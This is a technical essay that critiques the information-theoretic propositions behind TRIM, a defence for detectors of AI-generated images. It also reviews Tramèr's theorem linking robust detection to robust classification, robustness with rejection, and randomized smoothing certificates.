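H(A|B) is the average entropy of A once B is known. Smith and Gal applied this measure to a network's weights. TRIM's propositions mostly apply it to a detector's features, the internal numbers the detector uses to compute its logits.

If "real" and "fake" are equally common, the label has an entropy of 0.69 nats. A feature that always matches the label has 0.69 nats of mutual information with it, and an unrelated feature has none. A two-valued feature that matches the label 90% of the time has 0.37 nats, and so does one that matches it only 10% of the time, because anyone who knows that the feature is usually wrong can flip its value. Mutual information therefore measures what an ideal reader could learn from the features. A classifier can be wrong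 every time even if its features fully determine the label.

Conditional mutual information, I(A;B|C), is the same quantity for someone who already knows C. It can't be negative, because extra knowledge never raises uncertainty on average. The chain rule splits the information that two quantities together contain about a label Y:

I(A,B;Y) = I(A;Y) + I(B;Y|A)

Under the data-processing inequality, if someone computes B from A without any other access to Y, B can't contain more information about Y than A does. Blurring an image therefore can't add information about its true label. When a classifier does better on the blurred copy, it is making better use of the information already in the original.

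### Can an attack destroy label information?

Let Z be the features of a clean image, S the shift an attack causes in them, and Z′ = Z + S the features of the attacked image. Proposition 1 is

I(Z′;Y) ≈ I(Z;Y) + I(S;Y|Z)

By the chain rule, the right-hand side is exactly the information that Z and S together contain about the label. The proposition therefore treats the sum of Z and S as no less informative than the two separately. Since the conditional term can't be negative, it also implies that an attack never destroys label information. The exact equation has one more term:

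I(Z′;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(S;Y|Z) − [H(Y|Z′) − H(Y|Z,S)]

The bracketed term is the information lost by adding Z and S. It is never negative and can be large. The table shows three invented attacks on a single-feature detector, with information measured in nats.

| Clean feature | What the attack does | Clean information | Conditional term | Total under Proposition 1 | True information after the attack |
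|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for real, −1 for fake | Moves every image to 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| +1 for real, −1 for fake | Swaps the two values | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0 for every image | Moves real images to −1 and fake ones to +1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The proposition rules out moving every image to 0, because that would destroy all the label information. Swapping the values makes the detector wrong every time but preserves the information, so inverting the detector's labels recovers the true ones. When the clean feature is useless, an attacker who knows the true labels writes them into the images. Something similar probably happened in the cross-generator tests, where TRIM did better on attacked images than on clean ones. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the attack uses the true label.

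Zhang and colleagues reach their proposition by assuming that the bracket is about zero. They point out that Z and S together determine Z′, which is true but shows only that the bracket isn't negative. They also write that the sum contains all the information in both parts, but in general it doesn't, since a sum of 5 can come from 2 + 3 or 1 + 4.

They cite Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Mutual Information Estimation*, for this step, but that paper keeps the bracket in its theorem and drops it only in a corollary. In the appendix, Zhou and colleagues explain that the bracket vanishes if one can recover the clean image and the noise from their sum. They admit that this is difficult, but argue that they know both parts because they made the attacks themselves. That argument is weak, because their knowing both parts doesn't change what the sum contains.

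Their corollary doesn't need the argument, though, because it uses the classifier's output in place of the true label. The classifier computes that output from the attacked image, so once the image is known, its two parts add no information about the output and the bracket is exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues use the true label instead, which isn't computed from the attacked features, so the bracket can be as large as 0.69.

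### The measurements behind Proposition 1

Zhang and colleagues tracked these quantities during adversarial training to try to explain why it fails on AI-generated images. They estimated the information in the features as H(Y) minus the average classification loss, and the conditional mutual information as the clean loss minus the loss under attack. If the clean loss is 0.1 and the attacked loss is 0.6, the second estimate is −0.5, but conditional mutual information cannot be negative.

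The estimate can be much further off. If PGD causes images to be misclassified by a margin of 20, the loss is about 20 and the estimated information is −19.3 nats, even if the attacked features fully determine the label. The loss measures how well this detector uses its features, so the estimate is only a lower bound on the information in them.

The measurements can't test Proposition 1 either. Zhang and colleagues calculate the conditional term as the difference between the other two estimates, so the three always add up. They also report that the information in the clean features stays near zero when training collapses. By their formula, this only means that the clean loss stays near 0.69, which describes the collapse in other units without explaining it.

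### Does the feature shift predict high or low entropy?

Proposition 2 is meant to justify using entropy as a substitute for the feature shift. Let Ŷ be a label drawn from the output probabilities for an attacked image, so that H(Ŷ|Z′) is the average prediction entropy of the attacked images. According to the proposition, this average is about equal to H(Ŷ|S) when attacks succeed and to H(Ŷ|Z) when they fail.

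Neither equation determines whether the entropy is high or low. If an attack gives each wrongly predicted label a probability of 0.51, the prediction entropy and the entropy of Ŷ given the shift are both 0.693. If another attack gives each wrongly predicted label a probability of 0.9999, and the direction of the shift shows which label that is, both entropies are 0.001. Both attacks satisfy the proposition, so TRIM's two-sided band is based on the entropies that Zhang and colleagues observed under particular attacks.

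The proof also relies on an intuition that fails for two classes. Zhang and colleagues argue that a prediction is either right or wrong, so it depends mainly on the clean features or mainly on the shift, and the two share little information about the prediction. But if the detector is perfect and an attack confidently reverses every label, the clean features reveal the true label and therefore the prediction, which is always the opposite. The shift also reveals the prediction, so the shared information is 0.69 nats, the largest possible value.

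One can prove a weaker relation without that intuition. The output depends only on Z′, which Z and S determine, so

H(Ŷ|Z′) = H(Ŷ|Z,S) ≤ H(Ŷ|S)

The average prediction entropy can't exceed the uncertainty that remains when only the shift is known. This bound holds for both successful and failed attacks, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

### What the KL divergence bounds

Proposition 3 concerns TRIM's KL test. Let p be the prediction for the received image and q the prediction for its blurred, cropped or flipped copy. Let B be the features before the alteration, A the features after it, and L a label drawn at random from p. Zhang and colleagues suppose that the change in features, B − A, is strongly related to L after a successful attack and only weakly related for clean images. They can't compute this dependence, so they bound it:

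I(B − A; L|A) ≤ average KL(p‖q)

This bound is correct. A and B − A together determine B, and L depends only on B, so the left-hand side is exactly H(L|A) − H(L|B). The assumption that fails in Proposition 1 holds here because the detector's own output generates the label L.

To find the gap, group together the images whose altered copies have the same features, and let r be the average of p within a group. For each image,

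KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / rₖ) + Σₖ pₖ log(rₖ / qₖ)

Within a group, r and q are fixed and p averages to r, so the second sum averages to KL(r‖q). The first sum averages to the mutual information. Over all images, therefore,

average KL(p‖q) = I(B − A; L|A) + average KL(r‖q)

The next table uses an extreme alteration that makes all the copies look the same, so that there is only one group.

| Original predictions | Prediction for every copy | Average KL | Mutual information | Gap |
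|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half (1, 0), half (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Half (1, 0), half (0, 1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| All (0.99, 0.01) | (0.3, 0.7) | 1.14 | 0 | 1.14 |

The average divergence is an upper bound on the dependence, so if it is 0.01 nats, the dependence can't exceed 0.01 nats. But TRIM flags large divergences, and inferring strong dependence from those would require a lower bound. If every image gets probabilities (0.99, 0.01) before the alteration and (0.3, 0.7) after it, the alteration has only biased the detector towards one label. The mutual information is then zero, but the divergence still exceeds CNNSpot's threshold of 1.

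The proof also shows that equality requires only that q equals r, not that the alteration leaves the features unchanged, as the stated condition says. In the table, half the predictions are (1, 0), half are (0, 1), and the prediction for every copy is (0.5, 0.5). The bound is exact in this case, even though the alteration has erased every difference between the images.

For NPR and FreqNet, the argument hardly applies, because TRIM only flips their images. A flip loses no information, since flipping again restores the original. If the features of the flipped copy are detailed enough to identify the image, A determines B, and the mutual information is zero for both clean and attacked images. The divergence then consists entirely of the gap. The test may still work in practice, but for the same reasons as other flip tests, not because of this proposition.

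The bound also applies to an average, while TRIM judges one image at a time. A single image can have a large divergence even when the average is small. If 99 images have a divergence of zero and one has a divergence of 3, the average is 0.03. The average limits only how many images can have large divergences. When it is 0.01, at most 1% of images can have a divergence above 1. The best support for the KL test is again empirical. Zhang and colleagues plotted the divergences for CNNSpot and UnivFD, and successful attacks generally had higher values than clean images.

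### A robust detector would give a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a result that applies to any detector. Tramèr treats the classifier and detector as one system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the clean image correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within ε.

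According to the theorem, anyone with a system that is robust at ε on a certain share of images can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2 on at least the same share. Its clean accuracy is at least as high as the original system's. For a detector that is robust at 8/255, the classifier receives an image that an attacker has altered by up to 4/255 and works as follows:

1. Run the system. If it outputs a label, keep that label.
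2. If it rejects the image, search all inputs within 4/255 of it for one that the system accepts, and output that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

If the system is robust on the clean original, the search must succeed, because the original lies within 4/255 of the received image and the system accepts it. The search may find a different input first, but that input is also within 4/255 of the received image, which is within 4/255 of the original, so it is at most 8/255 from the original. Any label the robust system outputs at that distance is correct.

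Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits only 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two wrong digits but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer codeword.

With two classes, inverting the label of every rejected image would avoid the search but could introduce errors, because a robust detector may also reject altered images that still have the right label. TRIM has this weakness when an attack makes the detector less certain of a correct label.

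The theorem also works in reverse. One can build a detector that is robust at ε from a classifier that is robust at ε/2, by rejecting any input that has another input within ε/2 that the classifier labels differently. This detector may lower clean accuracy, because it also rejects clean images close to the decision boundary.

### What the theorem implied for published detectors

Tramèr uses the classifier to check whether published claims are plausible. He doesn't propose it for practical use, because the search in the second step is usually intractable for a neural network. The construction needs no more training data than the original detector. If a detector's claims imply a classifier far better than any known one, either its developers have unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification or their claims are wrong.

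He applied this check to 14 detectors. Where a paper gave no robust accuracy, he calculated a lower bound by subtracting the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. For 12 of the 14, the claims implied a classifier much more robust than the best available at the time. The table covers four detectors from earlier sections.

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy implied by its results | Best classifier at half the budget |
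|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet, L2 distance of 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 distance of 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

One of the other detectors was claimed to reach at least 74% on MNIST at an L2 distance of 8.9. That distance is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker allowed to change an image that much could turn one digit into another.

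Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr read their results as estimates of worst-case robustness. A paper that claims only to catch certain fixed attacks doesn't imply a breakthrough. Passing Tramèr's check also doesn't show that a detector is sound. The claims by Roth and colleagues are consistent with what the best classifiers achieve, yet a later attack evaded their detector completely.

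### What the theorem leaves open

A fast and robust detector could exist even if every equally robust classifier were slow, because the theorem doesn't provide an efficient way to turn a detector into a classifier. Tramèr doubts that this gap helps defenders much, because robustness seems to be limited more by data than by computation. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is carrying that robustness over to new images. This evidence comes from current methods and a few theoretical models, and it is not a proof.

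Extra computation on each input can, in principle, make a defence more robust. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) constructs tasks in which an attacker can defeat any defence that fixes its model in advance within a given training budget, but a defence that does further computation after receiving the input can still answer robustly. However, these are generative tasks built from encryption for the proof, so the result is little evidence that extra computation helps with photographs.

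Detection also keeps an advantage, because it covers twice the distance that classification does. Tramèr found the same ratio in certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically guaranteed. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a detector reached 37% at 8/255. In *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023), a method that trains on the unlabelled test inputs kept 96.2% of its robust accuracy when it was allowed to reject inputs and the perturbation budget doubled from 0.3 to 0.6. The proof applies only to distances that obey the triangle inequality, so it doesn't cover adversarial patches measured by the number of adjacent pixels they change.

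The advantage shrinks if rejecting an input does harm. Under Tramèr's definition, a system may reject every altered image, however small the change. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that had a robust accuracy of 75.5% on MNIST at a budget of 0.4 and rejected only 1.8% of clean digits. But for 99.3% of the digits, a change of at most 0.02 per pixel could make it reject.

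Chen and colleagues therefore count a rejection as an error if the change is no larger than αε, where α is between 0 and 1. For two classes, they start with any classifier and reject all inputs within δε of its decision boundary. They prove that the new system's error rate is no higher than the original classifier's at a budget of

ε′ = max((α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε)

The best choice is δ = (1 − α)/2, which gives ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2. At a budget of 8/255, if rejecting a changed input never counts as an error, the problem reduces to classification at 4/255, as in Tramèr's theorem. If rejections count as errors for changes up to 4/255, the equivalent budget is 6/255. If they always count as errors, it is 8/255 and the option to reject doesn't help. Chen and colleagues also show that nobody can improve this bound in general.

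### A guarantee from predictions under noise

Randomized smoothing also uses predictions for altered copies, but it returns a label with a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classify many noisy copies, and output the most common label. Let p₁ be the probability of that label under the noise and p₂ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that no perturbation with an L2 size below

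R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the most probable label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With two classes, R is σΦ⁻¹(p₁). For σ = 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a label with a probability of 90% has a radius of 0.32, and one with a probability of 99% has a radius of 0.58.

The proof uses the classifier that is easiest to fool among all those with the same p₁, which is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. A perturbation of size d lowers this classifier's probability for the label to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p₁). The label's probability is at least this high for every other classifier with the same p₁. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the perturbation was chosen, so it holds even against attackers who know the whole defence. Noise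 tests such as the one from Roth and colleagues have no comparable theorem.

The next table gives the results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one shown.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
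| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

These radii are small compared with the usual L-infinity budgets. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 12.2. If every value changes by the same amount, a radius of 0.5 covers only about a third of one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it by sampling, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, p₁ is above 93% with 99.9% confidence, and the radius for two classes is 0.38 at σ = 0.25. If 10,000 copies all agree, the radius is 0.80, but running them takes 100 seconds per image at 10 milliseconds per pass.

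The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it guarantees only that the label stays the same. If a network labels every noisy photograph "towel", the smoothed classifier will output "towel" with a large certified radius. The base classifier must therefore be accurate on heavily noisy images. Ordinary networks usually aren't, so in practice someone has to train the network on noisy images or put a trained denoiser in front of it. Smoothing is training-free only for a defender who already has such a network or denoiser. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes a version that adds adversarial training and certifies larger radii, and lists several negative results on smoothing.

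Noise is probably a particular problem for detectors of AI-generated images. A σ of 0.25 corresponds to 64 steps on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. NPR and FreqNet rely on patterns so fine that Zhang and colleagues avoided even a slight blur, so this much noise might remove the patterns along with the attack.
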